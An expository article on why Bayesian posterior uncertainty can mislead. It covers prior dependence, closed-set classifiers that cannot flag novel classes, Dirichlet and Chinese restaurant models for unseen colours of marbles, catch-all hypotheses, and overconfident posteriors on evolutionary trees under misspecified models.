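# Why Bayesian posterior uncertainty can mislead: the choice of prior and classes the model does not contain

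## Priors, posteriors and the fixed list of classes

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every hypothesis under consideration and revises those probabilities as data arrive. The probabilities before the data form the prior, and the revised ones form the posterior. Much of the method's appeal is that each prediction comes with a measure of the remaining uncertainty. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to bring that benefit to neural networks, whose ordinary outputs include no reliable estimate of their own error. But this measure covers only uncertainty among the hypotheses in the model. When the data do not bear on a question, the prior determines how much uncertainty remains. The posterior may also show very little uncertainty even when none of the model's hypotheses is true.

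### Bayes' rule and prediction

Write w for a hypothesis and D for the data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

Here p(w) is the prior, and the likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed data if w is right. The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), gives the example of a coronavirus test that is right 80% of the time, for an infection that one person in a thousand carries. A positive result raises the probability of infection from 0.1% to only 0.4%. Among 100,000 people, 80 of the 100 carriers test positive, but so do 19,980 of the 99,900 healthy people. If the same test were used in a clinic where half the patients carry the virus, a positive result would mean an 80% chance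 of infection, because the prior would be 50% instead of 0.1%.

To predict an outcome y for a new input x, a Bayesian does not pick the best hypothesis and discard the others. Every hypothesis yields its own prediction, and each counts in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. If the plausible hypotheses give different predictions for x, the average spreads out, and this spread makes the method more cautious.

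### Bayesian neural networks

A neural network computes its output from its input using weights, numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the weights, close to the MAP solution, which is the setting with the highest posterior density. A Bayesian neural network instead has a prior and a posterior over the weights, so each hypothesis w is one complete setting of them. People rarely hold beliefs about individual weights, so the prior is usually a convenient assumption. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the choice of prior affects the posterior and that researchers have examined it too little.

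Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. The denominator p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which may number in the millions, and no formula solves it. The predictive integral has the same trouble. The usual way round is to draw M settings w₁ to w_M from the posterior, or from some stand-in for it, and to average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_M)]

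Each term requires one run of the network, so a closer approximation takes more computing. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling produces the draws by a random walk through the space of weights. The rules for each step ensure that, in the long run, the walk visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. Those rules depend only on the ratio of the posterior densities at two points, in which p(D) cancels. The method is slow for networks, and most practitioners use one that takes less computing, such as fitting a simple distribution near one good setting of the weights or training a few networks separately.

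### No probability for "none of these"

A classifier must choose among K classes that its designer listed beforehand. For each class k the network computes a score f_k, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k | x, w) = exp(f_k) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

The K numerators add up to the denominator, so the K probabilities sum to one for every input and every setting of the weights. Summing the posterior predictive distribution over the classes then gives

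Σₖ p(k | x, D) = ∫ [Σₖ p(k | x, w)] p(w | D) dw = ∫ 1 × p(w | D) dw = 1

This calculation does not depend on the prior or the data, and its result holds for exact inference as well as for the crudest approximation. An average of distributions over cats and dogs is another distribution over cats and dogs, so it assigns zero probability to an airplane.

Softmax outputs can also be read as conditional probabilities. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) writes softmax as the probability of a class given the input and given that the input belongs to a known class. Getting the unconditional probability requires multiplying by the probability that the class is known. The model omits this factor, which amounts to setting it to one. Researchers call this the closed-set assumption. It is harmless in a laboratory test where every image belongs to a listed class, but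 it fails in an open environment, where inputs from novel classes (classes absent from the list) can appear.

Bendale and Boult (2015) argued in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that probabilities over the known classes should not sum to one when unknown classes will occur. In their examples, a standard image network classified a picture of rocks as "baseball" and a picture of an unfamiliar fish as "hammerhead shark".

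Any warning that an input belongs to an unknown class must therefore come from an indirect signal. People commonly hope that the classifier will spread its probability thinly over the known classes when the input is unfamiliar, so that a low top probability or a high entropy can serve as the warning. Bendale and Boult distinguish this rejection of uncertain predictions from the rejection of unknown classes, and found that it helped only weakly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why it can fail. Training a classifier on cats and dogs encourages it to learn features that separate cats from dogs, but not features that separate both from airplanes. If an airplane happens to share a feature that marks dogs, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence.

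### The two parts of predictive entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, in units called nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. The entropy of the posterior predictive distribution splits exactly into two terms:

H[average prediction] = average of H[each prediction] + I(y; w)

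The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew the right hypothesis. The second is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the label and the weights. It is the uncertainty that learning the right hypothesis would remove, and it is zero when all plausible hypotheses give the same prediction.

Take two hypotheses with posterior probability one half each, and two classes, A and B.

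| Probability of A under the two hypotheses | Average | Total entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

The averaged prediction is one half in both of the first two rows, and only the split distinguishes them. If the hypotheses confidently predict opposite outcomes, more data could help. If both predict one half, the input is inherently ambiguous under this model.

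In the third row, the input belongs to a class C that is not on the list. Both hypotheses give A a probability of 0.99, so the total uncertainty is 0.056 nats and the epistemic part is zero. A clear example of A produces the same predictions and therefore the same figures, so no other summary of the predictions could distinguish the two cases. Some researchers split the variance of each class's probability instead of the entropy, but the epistemic variance in this row is also zero. If the two hypotheses had disagreed about the input from C, the epistemic part would have been positive. Epistemic uncertainty therefore works as a proxy for novelty when plausible hypotheses happen to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, but Bayes' rule does not guarantee that they will.

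The last row shows a separate weakness. The hypotheses favour different classes, yet the epistemic part is tiny because each prediction is so diffuse. Gillis and Trappenberg list this pattern among the known faults of the measure. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites another fault, that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. Mutual information is still the standard measure. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks but keeps it, citing its success at choosing which examples to label next and at detecting unfamiliar inputs and likely errors.

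### Novel classes and altered images

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. For a classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs, a fox is out of distribution because its class is new. A pencil drawing of a dog is also out of distribution, though its correct label is still on the model's list. Researchers call the first case semantic shift and the second covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes, since a drawing of a fox would differ from the training data in both ways.

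Papers use "out-of-distribution" in different ways, which matters when reading their experiments. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) observes that some researchers use the term only for new classes, while others include changes of style or setting. *COOkeD* (2025) uses the narrower meaning and counts altered images of known classes as ordinary inputs, because the classifier should be able to label them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change in which inputs appear, but not in the relation between input and label. For example, a dog wearing a raincoat should still be labelled a dog. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that the model should make no prediction when an input belongs to a new class.

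When a photograph of a dog is blurred, "dog" is still one of the model's classes, so a rise in entropy reflects real doubt about the label. The model has no class for the fox, so entropy measures only how hard it is to choose between two wrong labels. Good results on blurred or noisy images are therefore weak evidence that posterior uncertainty will be reliable on novel classes.

### Calibration, AUROC and the false positive rate

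A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that good calibration on ordinary data is a poor guide to how a classifier behaves once the data shift.

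When inputs belong to classes the model does not contain, every prediction is wrong, so accuracy is zero. The model's probabilities must still sum to one over its K classes, so the highest is at least 1/K. The calibration error on such inputs is therefore at least 1/K, or one half for a two-class model, regardless of the prior or the quality of the inference.

Detection needs a different measure, one that depends only on how inputs are ranked. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random out-of-distribution input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, used an approximate Bayesian method to compute its predictive entropy, and tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, a good result for a model with no clothing class, but some garments received very low entropy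 and some malformed digits received high entropy.

AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, but a detector in use needs one. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, then report the false positive rate, which is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that also pass. ("Positive" here means "accepted as ordinary"; some papers use it the other way round.) Li and colleagues computed this rate for 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With scores based on label uncertainty, the rate averaged above 60%. They also found that these scores can confuse ordinary inputs with novel ones. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are ordinary inputs but have high label uncertainty, and the scores separated them from novel classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Telling digits from clothes is much easier than either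 of these tasks, so a single AUROC means little unless the reader knows which two datasets were compared.

### Two questions for the cases

When the training data carry no information about a quantity, the prior alone determines the posterior uncertainty about it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example that can be solved by hand. Inputs come from two locations, and all the training data come from the first, where labels are fair coin flips. At the second location, the label always equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and the prior gives each value probability 0.5. Data from the first location carry no information about the bit, so the epistemic uncertainty at the second stays at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however much of that data the learner sees. A single observation at the second location would remove it. With a prior of 0.9 on the value 1, the learner would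 keep predicting 1 with probability 0.9, and the uncertainty would stay at 0.325 nats. The training data could not show either prior to be wrong. Young also shows that if a small fraction η of the training inputs comes from the second location, the uncertainty shrinks, but the learner needs on the order of 1/η observations before the change is noticeable.

Posterior uncertainty also leaves out classes the model does not contain. In Young's example, the truth is one of the hypotheses, and the learner's doubt about it is visible in the probabilities. A novel class has no corresponding hypothesis, and more data from the known classes, a better sampler or a different prior over the same weights will not create one. These changes can still affect whether the plausible hypotheses disagree about the unfamiliar input, and therefore whether the proxy gives any warning.

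## A bag of marbles with unlisted colours

A bag holds an unknown mixture of coloured marbles. An observer draws one, notes its colour, puts it back and shakes the bag. After ten draws, the observer has seen red six times and blue four times, and wants to know how likely the next marble is to be red and how likely it is to be green. The answers can be computed without approximate inference, so anything odd about them comes from the prior and the list of colours.

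### How the list changes the prediction

Suppose the observer lists K colours and writes θ_k for the unknown share of colour k in the bag. The usual prior for such shares is the Dirichlet distribution:

p(θ) ∝ θ₁^(α₁−1) × … × θ_K^(α_K−1)

Each α_k works like a number of imaginary marbles of colour k that the observer has already seen. Bayes' rule adds the real counts n_k to the imaginary ones, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with n_k + α_k in place of α_k. Averaging over it gives the posterior predictive distribution:

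P(next is k | D) = (n_k + α_k) / (n + s)

Here n is the number of draws and s is the sum of the α's. The uniform prior sets every α_k to 1. If the list is {red, blue}, red has probability 7/12, blue 5/12 and green 0. If the observer adds green to the list, green gets 1/13 and red falls to 7/13. With ten colours on the list, the eight unseen ones share 8/20 and red has 7/20. Lengthening the list from two colours to ten lowers the probability of red from 58% to 35%, even though the draws are the same.

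Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, sets out four priors that statisticians have proposed for a state of ignorance. Applied to the ten draws, they give these predictions:

| Prior | α for each colour | Red, 2 listed | Red, 3 listed | Red, 10 listed | All unseen, 3 listed | All unseen, 10 listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Perks | 1/K | 0.591 | 0.576 | 0.555 | 0.030 | 0.073 |
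| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.591 | 0.565 | 0.433 | 0.043 | 0.267 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.583 | 0.538 | 0.350 | 0.077 | 0.400 |

Only Haldane's prior is unaffected by the list of colours. But after a single red marble is drawn, it gives probability 1 to the next marble being red, which Bernard rejects as an unreasonable account of uncertainty.

The data give some evidence about which list is right. Under the uniform prior, the observed sequence is 6 times as probable with two listed colours as with three, and 8,398 times as probable as with ten. An observer who gave the three lists equal prior probability would end up with about a 1.1% chance of an unseen colour. That is sensible, but a colour on none of the three lists would still have probability zero.

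### Why a zero never recovers

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data. Cromwell's rule is therefore to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Even a very small nonzero prior allows learning. A hypothesis that starts at one in a million passes one half after twenty observations that each double its odds.

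If the model lists only red and blue, every possible setting of their shares gives green a probability of zero, which is a bigger problem than a zero prior on one hypothesis. When a green marble appears, its likelihood is zero under every setting, so p(D) is also zero and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The observer at least learns that the model is wrong. An image classifier with no fox class gets no such signal from a photograph of a fox, because the photograph comes without a label that could contradict the model.

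Cromwell's rule also does not help with possibilities that nobody has thought of. Zabell, in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), distinguishes an event that we considered and judged to have probability zero from one whose existence we never suspected. An observer can avoid the first mistake by giving the event a positive prior probability, but cannot do this for an event they have not thought of.

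### When data wash out the prior

The predictive formula is a weighted average of the observed share f_k = n_k/n and the prior's expected share t_k = α_k/s:

P(next is k | D) = [n/(n + s)] × f_k + [s/(n + s)] × t_k

After n draws, the prior's weight is s/(n + s). For the uniform prior over ten colours, s is 10, so the weight is one half after ten draws and about 1% after a thousand. Statisticians describe this as the data washing out the prior. Two observers who disagreed about red at the start will agree closely after a thousand draws, provided both gave the truth some prior probability and the draws bear on the question.

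The estimates from the two lists converge more slowly for unseen colours. After 1,000 draws of only red and blue, the three-colour list gives green a probability of 1/1003, while the ten-colour list gives the eight unseen colours a combined probability of 8/1010. Both probabilities are small, so the difference hardly matters to someone betting on red, but the premium for insurance against a new colour would be about eight times as high under the ten-colour list.

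Bernard rejects the claim that large samples make all the usual priors agree. In one of his examples, a certain type is absent from 100 observations, and the probability that its true share exceeds one in a thousand ranges from 0 to 0.905, depending on the prior. The data barely help to settle the question, because a type with a share of exactly one in a thousand would be absent from 100 observations about 90% of the time. In another example, 115 people are sorted by two traits, and one of the four combinations never occurs. Under the four priors in the table, the same hypothesis about how the traits are associated has probabilities of 0, 0.35, 0.57 and 0.80.

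### Intervals instead of a single prior

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces one prior with a set of priors and reports the range of answers they give. Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, took the bag of marbles as the model case and argued that conclusions should not depend on how the observer lists the possible colours. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes s and allows every possible division of it among the colours. The lowest probability for colour k comes from giving it almost none of s, and the highest from giving it almost all:

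n_k/(n + s) ≤ P(next is k | D) ≤ (n_k + s)/(n + s)

With s = 2, the probability of red lies between 6/12 and 8/12, blue between 4/12 and 6/12, and green between 0 and 2/12. K does not appear in the formula, so adding colours to the list does not change these intervals. Before the first draw every interval runs from 0 to 1, and after n draws its width is s/(n + s). A single prior cannot show this narrowing. Bernard points out that if two colours have come up equally often, the usual priors all give one half, whether after no draws or a thousand.

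The choice of s remains open. Bernard describes it as the number of observations needed to halve the initial imprecision, and suggests 1 or 2. A value of at least 1 covers the priors of Haldane and Perks for any number of colours. For predictions between two colours, the two extreme priors with s = 1 also reproduce the limits that non-Bayesian statisticians compute. But the interval does not cover every prior someone might defend. The uniform prior over ten colours gives red a probability of 0.35, well below Walley's lower limit of 0.5. Covering that prior would take s = 10, which would raise green's upper limit to 0.5. Bernard excludes such priors because they depend so heavily on the list of colours.

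*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that s = 2 is too small when some counts are zero, because the model then learns too fast. It recommends a range for s and, where prior knowledge exists, bounds on the expected shares. Suppose an expert expects green to make up between 5% and 20% of the bag. With s = 2, the ten draws give green an interval of about 0.008 to 0.033. If s may be anything from 2 to 10, the upper limit rises to 0.10. The extra width reflects the conflict between the expert's expectation and a sample with no green.

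Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer another interval method, which makes no assumption about the number of categories.

### The Chinese restaurant process

In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed adding one category for everything not yet observed. If red and blue are known beforehand, this category has a probability of 1/13 after the ten draws, the same as green would have if it were added to the list. De Morgan gave no clear justification for the rule, but Zabell's paper provides one.

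Zabell's urn model shows how the rule works. In its simplest form, the urn starts with a single black ball of weight a, and every coloured ball that enters later has weight 1. At each step someone draws a ball with probability proportional to its weight. A coloured ball goes back with another of the same colour, and the black ball goes back with a ball of an entirely new colour. After n draws the urn contains n coloured balls, so

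P(new colour) = a/(n + a)
P(colour j again) = n_j/(n + a)

Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process, because it resembles the choices of diners who prefer places with many customers but sometimes pick an empty one. With a = 1, after our ten draws, the probabilities for the next marble are 6/11 for red, 4/11 for blue and 1/11 for a new colour. If the eleventh marble is green, the probabilities become 6/12 for red, 4/12 for blue, 1/12 for green and 1/12 for another new colour. Green did not have to be listed in advance, and the ratio of red to blue stays at 6 to 4.

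The process is also the limit of the Dirichlet model as the number of listed colours, K, grows without bound and α shrinks so that Kα stays equal to a. The probability of a seen colour, (n_j + α)/(n + Kα), then approaches n_j/(n + a), and the total probability of the unseen colours approaches a/(n + a). Perks' prior keeps Kα equal to 1, which is why its row in the table changes so little.

Zabell, drawing on the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, argues that an observer can coherently hold a prior over colours they have never imagined, because the prior concerns how the draws fall into groups. The observer can have opinions about how common the most abundant colour is, or the second most abundant, without naming either. The central assumption is that the probability of a grouping depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the order of the draws and the names of the colours don't matter.

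The observer still needs a value for a. At n = 100, the probability of a new colour is 0.0099 if a = 1 and 0.091 if a = 10. As n grows, both probabilities shrink, but their ratio rises towards ten. Drawing more marbles therefore never removes the relative disagreement between observers who fix these two values in advance.

The observer can instead learn a from the number of different colours seen. In the Ewens sampling formula, which gives the probability of any grouping, a enters only through the factor

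a^k / [a(a + 1) … (a + n − 1)]

where k is the number of colours seen. The expected k after 100 draws is about 5 for a = 1 and about 24 for a = 10, so telling these values apart is easy. Even our ten draws, with two colours, favour a = 1 by a factor of 924. Finer distinctions take far more data, because k grows only with the logarithm of n. If a is really 1, the standard error of its estimate is roughly a factor of 1.7 after 100 draws, and still about 1.3 after a million.

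### Good–Turing and the colours seen once

The Chinese restaurant process ignores how the counts are distributed among the colours. Zabell uses a die to show why this distribution can matter. Suppose we know that one face is favoured and the other five are equally likely. In 100 throws, face one comes up 20 times. If the other faces come up 16 times each, face one is probably the favoured face, and its chance is about 0.20. If another face comes up 40 times instead, that face is favoured, and the best estimate for face one is 0.12. A uniform Dirichlet prior gives face one a probability of 21/106 in both cases, because the estimate depends only on that face's own count.

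According to Zabell, Alan Turing was apparently the first to notice how informative such patterns are, while breaking codes in the Second World War. His assistant I. J. Good later published on the subject. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability of a new colour is the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by n. This is the fraction of draws whose colour does not appear among the other draws, and so would have been new if that draw had come last.

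Two samples of ten draws can each contain five colours and still give different Good–Turing estimates of the probability that the next colour is new. The estimate is 0 if every colour appears twice, and 0.4 if one colour appears six times and the other four appear once each. The Chinese restaurant process with its best-fitting a gives about 0.25 for both samples, because they contain the same number of colours. For our own draws, six red and four blue, the Good–Turing estimate is 0, which is hard to believe after only ten draws. The estimate works better on large samples with many rare types. Statisticians have used related methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew.

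### "Something else" as a hypothesis

Philosophers of science face the same problem with theories in place of colours. In 1970 Abner Shimony discussed ending the list of theories with a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, report that Shimony advised against giving it a numerical prior. John Earman later described how a new theory could be "shaven off" the catch-all, taking some of its probability and leaving the probabilities of the older theories unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which is added to the list of possible causes of patients' symptoms. Earman was not satisfied with the scheme, because later theories would have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities and a scientific revolution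 may change the concepts scientists used to state the old theories.

Bayes' rule needs both a prior for the catch-all and a likelihood, the probability of the data if none of the listed theories is true. The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. Savage said that one can always add "something else" to the list, usually with a very small probability. Barnard asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know. Lindley replied that a posterior is conditional on the hypotheses people have suggested. Barnard objected that posteriors conditional on different lists need not be comparable.

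An example from Wenmackers and Romeijn shows how much depends on this missing number. A food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests come back positive, which has a likelihood of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. With equal priors, the inspector becomes 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is careless. But five positives out of five are very surprising under either hypothesis, so the inspector considers a third, that the test strips may be contaminated and make every test positive. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, the posterior for contamination is 99.97%.

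Suppose the inspector had included a catch-all from the start, with a prior of 1%. Its posterior after the five tests depends on the likelihood that she gives it:

| Probability of five positives under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 1/32 | 0.66 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00006 |

Savage's assurance that the catch-all is improbable therefore does little to justify ignoring it, since an improbable alternative can dominate the posterior if it explains the data much better than the listed hypotheses. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses the problem of leaving out implausible alternatives.

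Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all but leave its prior and likelihood as unknown quantities. These cancel when the inspector compares listed hypotheses, so she can still say that a careless kitchen is over three million times as probable as a careful one. That ratio stays the same when she adds the contaminated strips. Philosophers call the rule that old ratios should stay the same "reverse Bayesianism", and the Chinese restaurant process followed it when the green marble arrived. Critics of the rule deny that rational people must always follow it when they think of something new.

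de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all itself. Not knowing what a hypothesis says, she argues, does not mean knowing nothing about how probable it is. Someone who receives a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, without being able to name a third kind. Ordinary hypotheses can also be hard to assess, so she sees no defect peculiar to the catch-all. On her view, becoming aware of a new possibility means dividing an old one more finely, as when "neither novel nor poetry" splits into short stories and the rest. Standard Bayesian theory can represent that.

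Her reply is most convincing where experience shows how often "something else" turns out to be right, which is also the kind of evidence Good–Turing uses. It helps the inspector less, because even a good record of how often such inspections go wrong would not show how probable five positives are when the cause is unknown.

### Can anyone act on the intervals?

A range of probabilities for green may be too wide to guide a decision, depending on the stakes. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of L units if the next marble is green. It is worth taking if the probability of green exceeds 1/L. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.33, above Walley's upper limit of 2/12, so the precaution is not worth taking under any prior in the set. With L = 100, the threshold is 0.01, and the precaution is worth taking under some priors but not others. After 199 draws without green, the upper limit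 would fall below 0.01, and the precaution would not be worth taking under any of them.

A single prior would have given an immediate answer in the second case. With a uniform prior over red, blue and green, the probability of green is 1/13 and the observer should take the precaution, but with a uniform prior over only red and blue, it is 0 and the observer should not. The ten draws give no reason to prefer either answer. With a wide interval, the observer can at least see that the decision depends on which colours are listed.

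The objection is stronger where the range never narrows. Walley's lower limit for green stays at zero until a green marble appears, so someone who takes precautions only when they are justified under every prior will never prepare for a new colour. That person needs another rule, such as acting on the upper limit when the possible loss is severe.

Misreading a colour, even rarely, causes a more serious problem. Some priors in Walley's set put almost all their probability on bags in which every marble is green. Under these priors, the six reds and four blues can be explained as ten misreadings. No amount of data rules these priors out, so the interval for green stays at 0 to 1. Keeping the prior's expected shares away from 0 and 1 removes the extreme priors and lets the observer learn from the draws again, but the observer then needs some knowledge of the bag to justify the bounds.

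## Evolutionary trees when every candidate is wrong

Drawing a green marble that the model doesn't list exposes the model's error, but most wrong models give every possible observation some positive probability. The calculation then still produces a posterior, which can give a false hypothesis a probability close to 1. Biologists face this problem when they work out how species are related.

### Near-certainty about whales

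An evolutionary tree shows the order in which species split from their common ancestors. To estimate one, biologists align the same genes from several species, so that each column, called a site, holds the corresponding DNA letters. A hypothesis consists of a tree, the lengths of its branches (in expected changes per site) and a substitution model, which gives the rates at which letters change into one another. Together these determine the probability of every possible column. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed columns gives the likelihood, and averaging the likelihood over the prior on branch lengths and rates gives p(D | tree). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of each tree.

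Such a number is attractive because an ordinary confidence interval can't be put around a diagram like a tree. To compute the older measure of support, the bootstrap, biologists repeatedly draw sites at random with replacement, estimate a tree from each sample, and count how often the same tree comes back. *Phylogenetic Analyses* explains that biologists disagree about what the resulting percentage means. A posterior is easier to interpret because it is the probability that the tree is right, given the model and the prior.

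The posterior probabilities of evolutionary trees are often suspiciously high. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, in 1996, gave a tree of five ape species a posterior of 0.9999 from only 739 sites. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) reports that biologists now commonly print a posterior only when it is below 100%, because most are 100%.

Yang (2008), in *Empirical evaluation of a prior for Bayesian phylogenetic inference*, analysed mitochondrial genes from whales. In one comparison of five species, the main question was whether the minke whale or the grey whale branched off first from a group that also contains the fin and blue whales.

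| Data and substitution model | Branched off first | Posterior | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, all changes equally likely | Minke | 93% | 40% |
| DNA, unequal changes, rates vary among sites | Minke | 98% | 78% |
| DNA, as above, with separate rates for each codon position | Minke | 100% | 34% |
| Protein, fixed rates of amino-acid change | Grey | 100% | 56% |

The last two rows cannot both be right. With 14 species, two DNA models each gave about 100% probability to a different tree. Some other analyses were less confident, and a model of DNA triplets split its probability 49 to 51 between the two trees.

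The substitution model may be one cause of overconfidence in evolutionary trees. In simulations published in 2004, Huelsenbeck and Rannala found that tree posteriors were much too high when this model was too simple. They concluded that the posteriors were correct when the model matched the process that generated the data, but Morrison (2010), in *Bayesian posterior probabilities*, reads the same simulations as showing slight overconfidence even then.

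### A fair coin and two biased models

Yang and Zhu explain the overconfidence with a coin. The coin is fair, but the model contains only two hypotheses: the probability of heads is 0.4, or it is 0.6. Both have a prior of one half. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After h heads and t tails,

ln [P(0.6 | D) / P(0.4 | D)] = (h − t) × ln 1.5

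The lead of heads over tails, h − t, is a random walk that moves up or down by one with each toss. Its average is zero, but its variance grows by one per toss, so after n tosses its standard deviation is √n. The log odds therefore have a standard deviation of 0.405√n, which is about 40 after 10,000 tosses.

A posterior above 95% requires log odds above ln 19, or 2.94, which corresponds to a lead of 7.3. The lead is always even after an even number of tosses, so it must be at least eight. Both hypotheses stay below 95% only for the seven even leads from −6 to 6. Each of these has a probability of about 0.8%, for a total of 5.6%. The other 94% of datasets give one of two equally wrong hypotheses a posterior above 95%.

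Larger samples make this overconfidence worse. Yang and Zhu calculated that both posteriors stay between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets after 1,000 tosses, 8.8% after 10,000 and 0.9% after a million.

Suppose 5,050 of 10,000 tosses come up heads, one standard deviation more than expected from a fair coin. The odds for 0.6 over 0.4 are 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. The data are about 10⁸⁰ times as probable under a fair coin as under 0.6, but the posterior does not reflect this because the fair coin is not one of the candidates.

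### The nearest model need not be near

To measure how wrong a hypothesis is, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the true distribution of

ln (true probability of an observation / its probability under the hypothesis)

For a fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 nats per toss for both hypotheses, heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. When two hypotheses have different divergences, each observation shifts the log odds towards the one with the smaller divergence, on average by the difference between them. Over n observations, this drift grows in proportion to n and the random spread only in proportion to √n, so the drift eventually dominates. Berk showed in 1966 that when every model is wrong, the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest divergence.

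The candidate with the smallest divergence from the truth may still be far from it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.99. Then 50 heads in 100 tosses favour 0.9 by about 10⁴⁸ to one, and the posterior puts almost all its probability on 0.9. In more complicated settings, the posterior may not even converge to the nearest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted regressions that assumed constant noise to data in which the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models of ever higher dimension.

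When one hypothesis is only slightly nearer the truth, the drift can take a long time to show. If 0.42 replaces 0.4 in the coin example, it is less wrong than 0.6, but the drift exceeds one standard deviation of the random spread only after about 2,400 tosses. Yang and Zhu found that at 1,000 tosses, 14.8% of datasets give the worse hypothesis a posterior above 99%. The rate of such errors stays above 1% from 36 tosses to 11,611.

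### Good, bad and ugly comparisons

Yang and Zhu sort comparisons between equally right or equally wrong models by how the posterior behaves as the data grow without limit. In the "good" case, it settles on the same sensible value in essentially every dataset. This happens when the models are identical or overlap around the best fit. For example, suppose one model of a fair coin allows any probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and another allows any value between 0 and 1. With uniform priors, the narrower model's posterior approaches 5/6, because its prior density at 0.5 is five times as high.

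In the "bad" case, the posterior never settles and varies at random between datasets. Suppose an analyst tests an accurate balance against two models, one in which it reads too low by an unknown amount and one in which it reads too high. Both models fit best when the error is zero, where they make identical predictions. If the assumed measurement noise is correct, the posterior of either model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the analyst understates the noise, extreme values become more common. Yang and Zhu think this does little harm in principle, since a careful analyst would notice that the estimated error is close to zero under both models.

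The two biased coins belong to the "ugly" case, in which the models are equally wrong but make different predictions even at their best fit. As the data grow, each model's posterior probability goes to 0 in half of all datasets and to 1 in the other half. This can also happen when the models have unknown parameters. In one of Yang and Zhu's examples, two models estimated the mean of some measurements but assumed different wrong variances. With 100 measurements, the worse model received a posterior probability over 99% in 5% of datasets.

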